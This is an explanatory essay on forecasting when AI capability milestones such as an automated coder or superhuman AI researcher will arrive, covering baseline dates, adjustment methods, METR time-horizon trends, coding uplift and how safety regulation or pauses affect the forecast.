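# Forecasting when an AI capability milestone will arrive by adjusting a baseline date

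## What it means to adjust a baseline date

Forecasts about artificial intelligence often predict the year in which an AI system will first reach a *milestone*, meaning a defined AI capability. One common way to make such a forecast is to start with a *baseline date* from a trend line, a model or a survey, and then move it to account for factors that the source leaves out. Each move, made for one named factor, is an *adjustment*. The forecaster's final view is the *all-things-considered forecast*.

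Suppose it is the start of 2027, and the milestone is an AI system that can complete a month-long software project without help. For some years, testers have measured the length of the tasks that the best systems can complete. That length has grown steadily, and if the trend continues, it will reach one month at the start of 2030. But the test tasks have clear instructions and are marked by a program, while real projects involve vague aims, old code and colleagues who change their minds, so 2030 looks too early. The forecaster has to decide whether to move the date by one year or by five, and whether to be as sure of the new date as of the old one.

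Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) disputes the best-known trend line used for such forecasts, which comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Using data from inside OpenAI, Naam argues that the length of real research task its systems could handle with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. Someone who accepts his argument would move a date based on the chart later, but would still have to decide how much later.

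### Why a forecast is a spread of dates

A forecaster who draws such a line to 1 January 2030 considers a range of dates possible, some more likely than others, and usually expresses that range in percentiles. The forecaster gives the milestone a 10% chance of arriving by the 10th percentile date and a 90% chance of arriving by the 90th. The *median* is the 50th percentile. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) explains percentiles in terms of bets. A person's 90th percentile for a quantity is the value at which that person would just accept odds of nine to one that the truth will not exceed it.

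In the example, the 10th percentile is the start of 2028, the median is the start of 2030 and the 90th percentile is the start of 2036, which are one, three and nine years away. The late side is longer because the milestone cannot arrive before today but can easily be a decade late. A lognormal curve, which is lopsided in the same way, passes through all three dates and gives the other percentiles.

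The same spread can also be expressed as a *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that the milestone arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. The curve gives a 50% chance of arrival by the start of 2030 and 63% by the start of 2031. The chance of arrival during 2030 is therefore 13%, and dividing that by the 50% chance that the milestone has not arrived before 2030 gives a hazard rate of 26% for that year. A hazard rate can also be converted into a median date. If the hazard rate is a steady 20% a year, the chance that the milestone has not arrived after three years is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so the median is just over three years away.

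A forecaster can estimate a hazard rate even from a record with no successes. Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" model, as described by the research institute Epoch AI, treats AI research as a series of trials that have all failed so far. Laplace's rule of succession, the simplest rule for such a record, gives the next trial a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success after *n* failures in a row. With one trial a year from 1956, when the field is usually said to have begun, to 2020, the hazard for the next year is 1/66, or about 1.5%. Davidson generalised the rule because Laplace's version implies a 50% chance of success in the first year, which is absurdly high for AI.

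Many published dates are also *conditional forecasts*, which give the chance of an event assuming something else holds. For example, someone might give a 50% chance by 2030 if nobody deliberately slows development, but 20% if there is a long pause. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes forecasts this way. Its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), roughly an AI that can do all AI research without human researchers, will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This assumption is called the *technically feasible pace* for short, and quoting "2027" without it changes the forecast.

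A conditional forecast also differs from a causal one, a distinction that Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* draws for forecasting in general. Governments are more likely to impose a pause when AI is advancing quickly. Progress before a pause may therefore be fast, so the difference between the forecast dates with and without a pause can understate the delay the pause causes.

### Where the method comes from

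Psychologists studying judgement first used "adjustment" as the name of a fault. Tversky and Kahneman observed that people often estimate a number by starting from an initial value, or anchor, and adjusting it, usually by too little. In their best-known demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune, asked subjects whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number that came up, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65, and paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

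The anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. Students who had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, which equals 40,320, gave a median estimate of 2,250. Others who saw the same product written from 1 upwards gave a median of 512.

A baseline date is an anchor of the same sort. Two people who agree entirely about an obstacle will probably reach different dates if one starts from 2030 and the other from 2040. People also make their ranges too narrow, because they choose a 90th percentile by adjusting upward from their best guess, and again they don't adjust far enough. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman cite, ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time missed it about 30% of the time.

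People's confidence depends partly on whether they are asked for a value or for the odds. The two psychologists had one group name a 10th or 90th percentile for each of 24 quantities, then showed the group's median answers to a second group and asked for the odds. Without bias the second group would have answered nine to one, but its median answer was three to one. The first group was overconfident, as outcomes it had put at 10% happened 24% of the time, while the second was too cautious, putting an average of 34% on outcomes that happened 26% of the time. So it is worth asking both "by what date am I 90% sure it will arrive?" and "how sure am I that it will arrive by 2036?", and looking closely at any gap between the answers.

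A second line of work offers a remedy, which is to look away from the case in hand. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, retells Kahneman's story of a team that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Somebody then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. About 40% had never finished, he said, and he could think of none that had finished in under seven years or had taken more than ten. The team carried on and needed eight. Its members had taken the *inside view*, which builds a forecast from the details of the project, its plan and its obstacles. The expert's second answer was an *outside view*, a forecast from what happened to comparable projects. (Psychologists call the optimism of the inside view the planning fallacy.)

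*Reference class forecasting* is a procedure for taking the outside view. Flyvbjerg, who credits the idea to Kahneman, Tversky and Lovallo, brought it into public works. The forecaster picks a class of similar finished projects, works out the distribution of their results, and places the new project in that distribution. This moves the best guess towards the class average and widens the range around it. For instance, using data on 172 road projects, Flyvbjerg estimated that a client would need to add 15% to the budget to bring the chance of overspending down to 50%, and 32% to bring it down to 20%.

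Forecasters can adjust dates in the same way. *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (Oxford Global Projects, 2020), a report for the UK Department for Transport, measured schedule overrun as actual duration divided by planned duration, minus one. Across 133 rail projects, the median overrun was 20% and the 80th percentile was 61%. By these figures, a railway planned to take 60 months has a median duration of 72 months and a one-in-five chance of taking more than about 97.

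Forecasters who take the outside view can still use what they know about the particular case, but only after they have set a baseline from similar cases. HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*, guidance for British officials, gives the example of a specialist hospital that is estimated to take 28 months to build. The official first adds the full 39% for projects of that type, which brings the estimate to 38.9 months. The official then lists the causes of delay that the planners have dealt with, such as inexperienced contractors, and reduces the addition to 29.7%, for an estimate of 36.3 months.

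Reference class forecasting is hard to apply to AI because there are no earlier arrivals of a superhuman AI researcher to count. Flyvbjerg concedes that a good class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view can miss outcomes beyond all precedent. Even with plenty of data, the forecast can depend heavily on the choice of class. In figures from Oxford Global Projects, the median schedule overrun for IT projects is 0% across 1,318 cases worldwide and 51% across 36 British ones. *Reference class forecasting*, by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, still lists the method's validity and range of application as open questions. It is safer for an AI forecaster to borrow the method's procedure (start from a distribution, then adjust its centre and width) than its percentages.

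### Four things an adjustment can do

"Move the date later" can mean several operations, which give different forecasts. In what follows, *t* is today, *T* is any date in the baseline spread, and *T′* is the date that replaces it.

A **shift** adds a fixed time *d* to every date *T*, giving *T′* = *T* + *d*. It suits a factor that causes the same delay no matter when the milestone would otherwise have arrived, such as a required year of testing before a finished system counts as reaching the milestone.

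A **stretch** multiplies the time remaining by *k*: *T′* = *t* + *k*(*T* − *t*). It suits a factor that slows the work throughout, such as a lasting shortage of computing power. A value of *k* below 1 moves the dates earlier.

A **split** divides the forecast into possible worlds, gives each world its own spread of dates, and combines the spreads into a *mixture*, weighting each by the chance of its world. With two worlds, if the first has probability *p*, the chance of arrival by any date is *p* times the chance in the first world plus (1 − *p*) times the chance in the second. A split suits an obstacle that may turn out not to exist.

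To **widen** is to leave the median alone and move the outer dates away from it, for doubts that could cut either way.

In the running example, the four operations give these results:

| Operation | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no adjustment | start of 2028 | start of 2030 | start of 2036 |
| Shift by one year | start of 2029 | start of 2031 | start of 2037 |
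| Stretch by a factor of 1.5 | mid-2028 | mid-2031 | mid-2040 |
| Split: 70% baseline, 30% three times as slow | early 2028 | early 2031 | 2042 |
| Widen: outer dates a factor of 4 from the median, up from 3 | October 2027 | start of 2030 | start of 2039 |

The medians of the shift, the stretch and the split all lie within about six months of each other, so a forecaster who reported only a median would hardly notice which one they had used. The methods differ more at the ends of the spread. The baseline gives a 10% chance of arrival during 2027. The stretch cuts that to about 4%, and the shift cuts it to zero, which is a very strong claim that the forecaster may not intend. The difference between the shift and the stretch also depends on the horizon. For a milestone two years off, a one-year shift and a stretch by 1.5 both add one year, but for a milestone ten years off, the stretch adds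 five years while the shift still adds one.

In the slow world, every waiting time is three times as long, so the chance of arrival by the start of 2030 is only 10%. The mixture gives 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38% for that date. Its median is only about a year later than the baseline's, but its 90th percentile is more than six years later. Averaging the medians of the two worlds would put the mixture's median in autumn 2031, about nine months too late.

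Real adjustments often combine operations. Applying the rail figures above both stretches the schedule and widens its range. Applying the worldwide IT figures leaves the median at the planners' estimate but moves the late end much later, since the 80th percentile of overrun is 58%.

In the example, the split seems the most honest choice if the forecaster does not know whether messy projects are a real barrier or a small nuisance. If he is sure they slow everything down by about half, he should stretch.

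### Experts, models and adjustment by hand

Instead of adjusting a baseline date, a forecaster can ask experts for a date and use it unchanged, or build a single model that includes every factor, so that nothing is left to adjust. Epoch AI reviewed ten forecasts of transformative or general AI, using figures from 2022. Five came from explicit models and five from judgement. The medians ranged from 2039, on the forecasting site Metaculus, to beyond the year 3000, in a model that extrapolated the rate of past insights. The judgement-based dates were mostly earlier, which Epoch AI took as a sign that the forecasters were using information that none of the models contained. Those forecasts are now out of date, but an expert's single date still doesn't show which factors it already includes.

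A comprehensive model is better in that respect, but it still relies on judgement. The AI Futures Project's model originally used METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The group used it to estimate when an Automated Coder (AC) would arrive, the point at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what time horizon an AC would need, and that perhaps no finite value would be enough. Earlier that year, Kokotajlo had cut his median estimate of the required time horizon from three years to one because a new model had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). This was one of several changes that moved his median for AC from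 late 2029 to mid-2028.

In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, mostly because of AI itself. Lifland and colleagues translated this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a less than 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. They had no time to rebuild the model, so they ran several simple extrapolations, most of which pointed to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They also kept only the model runs that matched the new estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for an SAR. Finally, they made their own all-things-considered forecasts. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), looked at the same evidence and put the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

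That episode helps show why forecasters still adjust by hand. News arrives faster than anyone can rebuild a model, and a modeller may know that a model's structure is wrong before knowing how to fix it. But Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, in the OTexts textbook section *Judgmental adjustments*, warn that practitioners adjust far too often, partly because changing a forecast makes it feel like their own. They advise adjusting only for important information that the model lacks, avoiding small adjustments, and writing down the reason for each one. A written reason also guards against *double counting*, which means adjusting for a factor that the baseline already includes. For example, someone who started from Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date and subtracted a year because coding systems had recently become so impressive would be counting the same evidence twice.

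## Fix the milestone and set the baseline date

To check a baseline for double counting, a forecaster needs to know exactly which event it dates and what evidence it rests on. The wording of the event can move the date by decades. In late 2023, a team led by Katja Grace surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for when machines could fully automate every occupation. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, yet the two dates are 69 years apart. These medians are now too old to use as a baseline, but the gap between them is a good reason to distrust any date given without the exact question.

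### Say what has to happen, and for whom

An AI capability usually arrives in stages, first working in a laboratory, then becoming available to the public, and later becoming cheap enough to replace the old way of doing the work. Trend lines tend to give a date for only one of these stages. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR publishes an estimate for a model only once the model is public, so a line through its estimates forecasts a public release. Someone forecasting the laboratory date has to subtract the time between a model's first working there and its release.

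Affordable use can come much later than either, and METR has tried to measure it directly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human buy the same amount of improvement. The AI is better value only below that budget. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, though METR calls this figure very uncertain. METR then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons were between $0 and $3,300, and the best two models gained about 1% and 1.5%. So AI had already reached the milestone "an AI speeds up the training of a language model", but not "an AI does so more cheaply than people on a $10,000 budget".

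The required success rate also affects the date. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's headline figures count a task length as achieved when a model succeeds only half the time, which is weak evidence of reliability. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, the horizon was about 16 hours at 50% success and 4 hours at 80%. The gap is two doublings, so if horizons double every four months, requiring 80% instead of 50% makes the date eight months later. The same calculation isn't possible for 99%, because METR would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure that horizon.

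A 50% success rate can combine tasks a model always completes with tasks it always fails. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a failed task may therefore never work.

Milestones defined by what a company would prefer can also be misread. A company could reach the Automated Coder milestone, for example, and still keep its human programmers, because people and AIs together might do better than either alone. Mowshowitz warns that people who compare timelines are often talking about different things. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, but they put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, one better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, at only 35% to 65% by the end of that year. Reports of "superintelligence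 in 2027" treat these two milestones as one.

In the running example, "an AI system that can complete a month-long software project without help" leaves most of this open. A better wording would be that a publicly sold system completes at least eight out of ten new projects to the satisfaction of the people who commissioned them. Each project would take an experienced programmer about 160 hours, and the system would have to cost less than the programmer's wages. A forecaster worried about what laboratories might do in private would drop the conditions about sale and price and get an earlier date.

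### Extrapolate a benchmark trend

To forecast a milestone's date, a forecaster needs a measurable quantity that grows towards it, such as METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled programmers and researchers to attempt each task, and takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the model's success rate, an S-shaped curve that falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%, or 80%. Task length measures how hard a task is for people, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works for 16 hours.

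METR found that exponential growth fitted the horizons of models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. If the doubling time stays constant, the wait is

months to arrival = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ present horizon)

where the logarithm counts the doublings still to come. Suppose the milestone needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, and the best measured horizon is 16 hours. The ratio is 125, which is about seven doublings. At four months each they take 28 months, and at seven months each they take 49.

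Both doubling times come from the same chart. METR's older estimate was seven months. The essay *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR revised its tasks in early 2026, put growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year recently, which is a doubling every 3.6 months.

The months run from the date of the model that set the present horizon. Since Claude Mythos Preview dates from early 2026, the 28 months end around the summer of 2028 and the 49 months in the spring of 2030. A forecaster who started counting in November 2026 would put both dates more than half a year too late.

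The required horizon is at least as uncertain as the doubling time, which most arguments about such forecasts focus on. The table shows the wait for four possible required horizons.

| Required horizon | Doublings from 16 hours | Months, doubling every 4 | Months, doubling every 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 | 24 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 | 49 |
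| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | 34 | 60 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | 41 | 72 |

With a requirement of one working year, lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven delays the forecast by 21 months. Raising the requirement from a month to ten years, with the doubling time held at four months, delays it by 27 or 28 months. A range of a month to ten years is not unreasonable for a milestone such as the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo cut the requirement from three years to one, and that change alone makes the forecast about six months earlier at a four-month doubling time.

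The formula can also give a range of dates. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that the doubling time is between four and seven months, and 80% sure that between 3.4 and 10.3 doublings remain. If the two are independent and each follows a lognormal distribution, the 10th percentile of the wait is 17 months, the median is 31 and the 90th percentile is 58. Counted from early 2026, those waits end in roughly autumn 2027, late 2028 and early 2031. Learning the exact doubling time would narrow the range only slightly, to between 18 and 54 months, while learning the exact required horizon would narrow it to between 24 and 41.

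The present horizon is uncertain too. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few tasks left for finding its upper limit. The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, or 15 months at four months each. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks, so the starting value in the example is at the very edge of what the set can measure. Adding harder tasks helps, but METR (2026) acknowledged that changing its pool of tasks also slightly changes the quantity it is estimating, so part of a jump between two editions of the chart may come from the new tasks.

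All these calculations assume a steady doubling time, which forecasters dispute more than any other assumption. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting at four months, seven doublings would take 21 months instead of 28. An unlimited number of doublings would take only 40 months, so any required horizon, however long, would be reached within that time. METR's data aren't enough to determine how much the growth will speed up or slow down. METR doesn't fit a curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing, and without one, tiny changes in the data would produce very different ceilings.

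### Compare benchmark hours with working hours

A trend in benchmark scores can date a real-world milestone only if success on the benchmark carries over to the real world. METR says the people who time its tasks have little context, so a "two-hour task" is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time. Models also did worse on METR's messier tasks, and substantially worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of by an automatic test. METR expects time horizons on different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

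Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks these faults are so bad that the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace skilled workers. He adds that few of METR's tasks require economising on a scarce resource, that none involve working with or against other agents, and that the human times come from a very small and unrepresentative sample. His conclusion seems too strong. An unrealistic test can still track progress if the difference between test and reality stays constant, because the difference then only shifts the date, but his objection would defeat this use of the chart if the difference kept growing.

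On 20 November 2026, METR tried to address part of the problem with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated public models on work that bears on AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, describes the design and results. METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set, along with more open-ended tasks and some that require judgement. It found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

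Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, is a plausible cause of this pattern. Laboratories have used it to make much of their recent progress in coding and mathematics. It works well when a program can check the answer at once, but it is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes months to show.

For a milestone that consists of checkable work, the update supports keeping the exponential trend. It is much less useful for forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would also need judgement. A score of zero useful evaluations can't be extrapolated, because it has no doubling time. The score is also hard to reconcile with the calculation behind the AI Futures Project's earliest date. In the model runs that the group kept in November, AI systems had typically matched a median human researcher in "research taste", the ability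 to pick promising research, by September 2026. The two findings don't contradict each other outright, because METR tested public models and designing evaluations is only one kind of research, but anyone who relies on those runs should want to know why the tested AI systems did so badly at it. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the same coverage, welcomed the more creative tests and said that much more work was needed.

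Naam uses records of AI at work inside Google and OpenAI instead of the benchmark. He estimates that models reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. He then uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general score that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, to find what METR's chart would imply for models of that strength. The implied horizons are 41 times longer than Google's and 33 times longer than OpenAI's. METR had expected a gap between its contractors and people who know a project well, but only of up to about tenfold.

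The right adjustment for such a gap depends on whether it is growing. A constant 33-fold gap delays the milestone by five doublings, or 20 months at four months each, so the forecaster should shift the dates. If real work also has a longer doubling time, the forecaster should stretch the dates. Naam argues that the gap is growing, but his evidence comes from OpenAI alone, since Google published figures for only one period.

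OpenAI's figures complicate his case. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through the midpoints of those ranges gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The same curves give an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, doubling every year and a half. Each curve rests on only two points, and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data. But if the pattern is real, Naam and METR could both be right about growth, because the agents would be getting much better at long tasks while still failing about as often at short ones.

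On METR's benchmark, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so METR expects higher success rates to follow the same trend. OpenAI's records give some reason to doubt that this holds at work. OpenAI's agents also did much better at some kinds of work than others, succeeding on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. Another possible explanation is that researchers hand over harder jobs as the agents improve, so a "ten-minute task" in October was harder than one in March.

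A forecaster who accepts Naam's figures, and so puts the present horizon at 16 minutes of real work, must also measure the required horizon in real work. Someone who chose a requirement of one or three years on METR's scale may have made it that long because benchmark tasks are easier than real ones. The original *AI 2027* scenario acknowledged that difference. Starting from its requirement and then moving the date later by another five doublings would count the gap twice.

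### Start from coding speed-up, revenue or effective compute

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues looked for other starting points because of the trouble with the required horizon. Their model uses *effective compute*, which is training computation multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. It projects how fast effective compute will grow and estimates how much an Automated Coder needs. The forecast date is when projected effective compute reaches that amount. They added coding speed-up and revenue to time horizon as ways of estimating the amount needed.

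Coding speed-up, or *uplift*, is how many times faster software engineers at the leading companies work because of AI. A value of 1 means no help at all, so the part that grows is uplift minus 1. The simple version of the method assumes that this part has a constant doubling time:

months to arrival = doubling time × log₂((uplift at the milestone − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder. Subtracting 1 from each uplift gives a ratio of 19, or about 4.2 doublings. These take 21 months, which moves the date from August 2026 to May 2028.

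This removes most of the uncertainty about the end point. The group's fuller model puts the required uplift at 32 instead of 20, but that adds less than four months. The main uncertainty is then the starting point, because nobody knows the present uplift precisely. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought those numbers were too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4. If the other two estimates stay the same, a present uplift of 1.04 puts the milestone in spring 2030, and an uplift of 4 puts it in September 2027.

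Surveys of staff probably overstate the speed-up. A constant exaggeration would have little effect on the estimated doubling time, but some of the reported growth may reflect rising enthusiasm. Anthropic's reported uplift went from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which means the part above 1 doubled about every two months. The group corrected for an unusually strong model and got a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months, a judgement informed by a survey, partly because colleagues he respects thought growth was slower.

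The revenue method assumes that customers pay in proportion to what AI can do. The group fitted an exponential curve relating the leading AI company's annualised revenue to capability on Epoch AI's index. Revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points. They extended the curve and guessed what revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Revenue is useful because companies count it carefully, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers instead of training new models. If a company kept its best coding system for its own use, the milestone would arrive before the revenue did.

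Forecasters can also use effective compute alone as the baseline if they have another reason to think a given amount will be enough. This handles changes in chip supply better than a trend over time does, because a slower build-up of computing power automatically moves the date later. But it reduces capability to a single quantity, and a poor training method with many chips may not produce the same abilities as a clever one with few. It also depends on training data keeping pace with algorithms, so the dates will be too early if good data becomes scarce.

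All three ways of setting the requirement gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which the group took as a somewhat encouraging sign. This agreement deserves only modest weight. The methods set different requirements for effective compute, but the group used the same projection of its growth to turn each requirement into a date, so an error in that projection would move all three dates in the same direction. The same few people also chose the inputs for every method, and they conceded that they might have unconsciously favoured dates they already believed.

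In November, with newer evidence, the simple methods agreed less. Lifland and colleagues got July or September 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher from a straight-line extrapolation of research taste. They got late 2027 from Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI had automated, and mid-2028 from staff reports of how much faster they worked. A baseline range should be at least as wide as the disagreement between reasonable methods, which here is about a year. Allowing for errors that the methods share would widen it further.

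### Ask a panel of experts

Asking a panel of experts requires no formula, but the forecaster relies on them having understood the question and thought about it for more than a few minutes. Grace's surveys give reason to doubt both. In the later survey, the two wordings of the question produced medians 69 years apart. The medians had also moved in a single year, from 2060 to 2047 for machines that could do every task and from 2164 to 2116 for full automation of occupations. Research did speed up that year, when ChatGPT appeared, but a group whose median can move by 48 years probably didn't hold a very firm view of the earlier date.

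Fixing the wording doesn't produce agreement either. The three forecasters at the AI Futures Project share a definition of the Automated Coder, a model, and the assumption of a technically feasible pace. In August these were their forecasts, which their November update has since overtaken:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
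| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters nearly agreed on the earliest plausible date. Their medians were about two years apart, but their 90th percentiles were 40 years apart. Their most important disagreement was over how likely the whole approach was to stall. A mixture of the three forecasts preserves that disagreement, which an average of the medians would hide.

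For most milestones, it is sensible to use the measure closest to the milestone's wording and check it against at least one source that doesn't share its data. For the month-long software project, that would be a time-horizon trend converted to real working hours, checked against a panel. Coding uplift fits the Automated Coder better, because that milestone is about how much the AI programmers are worth to the company. The forecaster should also note the date of every input, because in autumn 2026 a three-month-old baseline could already be badly out of date.

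### List what the baseline already contains

Extending a trend assumes that the conditions under which it was measured will continue. While METR was collecting its data, rival laboratories were racing each other, computing was getting cheaper, researchers were changing their methods, and companies were complying with ordinary laws. The trend's slope already reflects these conditions, so a forecaster avoids double counting by adjusting only for departures from them.

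| Factor | Already in the trend | A departure that could justify an adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Several well-funded laboratories racing each other | A merger of the leaders, or a large new entrant that adds talent or computing power |
| Cost | The usual yearly fall in the price of computing | A fall that becomes clearly faster or slower |
| Method | The changes of method that happened in those years | A barrier that changes of the usual size would not get past |
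| Regulation | Ordinary legal duties and routine safety testing | A binding pause or a cap on training |

To apply the test, the forecaster writes down how fast each factor changed in the measured years and how fast it will probably change from now on, then adjusts only for the difference. Suppose the price of computing fell by 30% a year throughout the trend. If it will keep falling by 30% a year, the forecaster should make no adjustment. If it will fall by only 10% a year, the forecaster should adjust for the 20-point difference.

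The slope also includes AI's help with research, at its level during the measured years. The reason to adjust for it now is evidence that this help has since grown, such as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Other baselines include different assumptions. An expert's date may already allow for future laws, and a forecaster who can't tell whether it does should ask the expert or use another baseline. If the baseline is a forecast for the technically feasible pace, the forecaster can add a chance of a pause without counting anything twice.

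The years a forecaster uses also determine which causes of progress the baseline already includes. METR's seven-month doubling time comes from a period before reinforcement learning used much of the laboratories' computing power. The faster trend since 2024 includes the growth of reinforcement learning, and Marcus suspects that much of the latest gain comes from tools wrapped around the models, such as programs that run and check their code. Someone who starts from a four-month doubling time and then moves the date earlier because reinforcement learning works so well counts its effect twice. *METR Time Horizons* predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing power and has less room to expand. A forecaster who agrees can move the date later, because the baseline trend does not include that slowdown.

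## Adjust for safety regulation and deliberate pauses

Whether to adjust a baseline date for safety regulation or a pause depends on what is being forecast. A forecast of when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive includes the effect of anything governments and companies do to slow it down, while a forecast of when one could arrive if nobody held it back covers only the technically feasible pace.

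### Decide whether the forecast includes a slowdown

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues, who are experienced forecasters, admitted that they had not been very clear about whether their forecasts adjusted for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention. Their supplementary materials implied that they did, but in practice they hadn't thought much about it, and some of them had explicitly assumed the opposite. They decided to forecast only the technically feasible pace from then on, and edited the materials to match. The group's older and newer dates may therefore be answers to different questions.

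The group chose a feasible-pace date because it considers one more informative than a guess at how likely various levels of slowdown are. The choice has other advantages. People who study benchmark trends have no special knowledge of Congress, and a date that combined technical and political forecasts would hide which part of it rests on which kind of knowledge. A reader who expects a pause can add one to a feasible-pace date, but can't easily take somebody else's guess out of a combined date. A government deciding whether to act also needs to know what happens if it does nothing. A forecast that already assumed a strong response would give a later date, which might persuade officials that no response was urgent. The AI Futures Project cares about that decision, since it also advocates a US–China pause in frontier research lasting a couple of years, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges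 for AI apocalypse avoidance*.

But most people who look up a forecast, perhaps to choose a career or plan an investment, want to know when the milestone will arrive. A feasible-pace forecast is also hard to check. If a law slows development and no Superhuman AI Researcher exists by 2029, nobody can say whether the group's forecast of 2027 was wrong. People could also reasonably disagree about whether a six-week delay at one company counts as a "substantial deliberate slowdown".

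It seems best to give both dates, starting with the feasible-pace one. Mowshowitz does part of this by giving his odds on the assumption that "we do nothing to slow down" and treating collective action as a separate possibility that would lengthen his timelines. The remaining step is to estimate how likely a slowdown is and how much time it would add.

### Find out which stage a rule delays

Many safety rules delay public access to a capability without changing the date it first works in a laboratory.

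| What the rule does | Date the capability first works in a laboratory | Date of public access |
|---|---|---|
| Requires reports or audits | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
| Requires approval or testing before release | Unchanged, apart from side effects such as lost revenue | Later |
| Restricts a company's internal use of a new model | Later, if the model would have helped with research | Usually later |
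| Blocks or caps training | Later | Later |

So far, American state laws mostly belong in the first row. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York (through its RAISE Act) require developers to publish a safety framework and system cards, which are reports on a model's capabilities and risks. A company can write these documents while it trains its next model, so the laws are no reason to move a laboratory date. Illinois SB 315 is no reason to move one either, unless its text lets an official stop a training run or restrict internal use.

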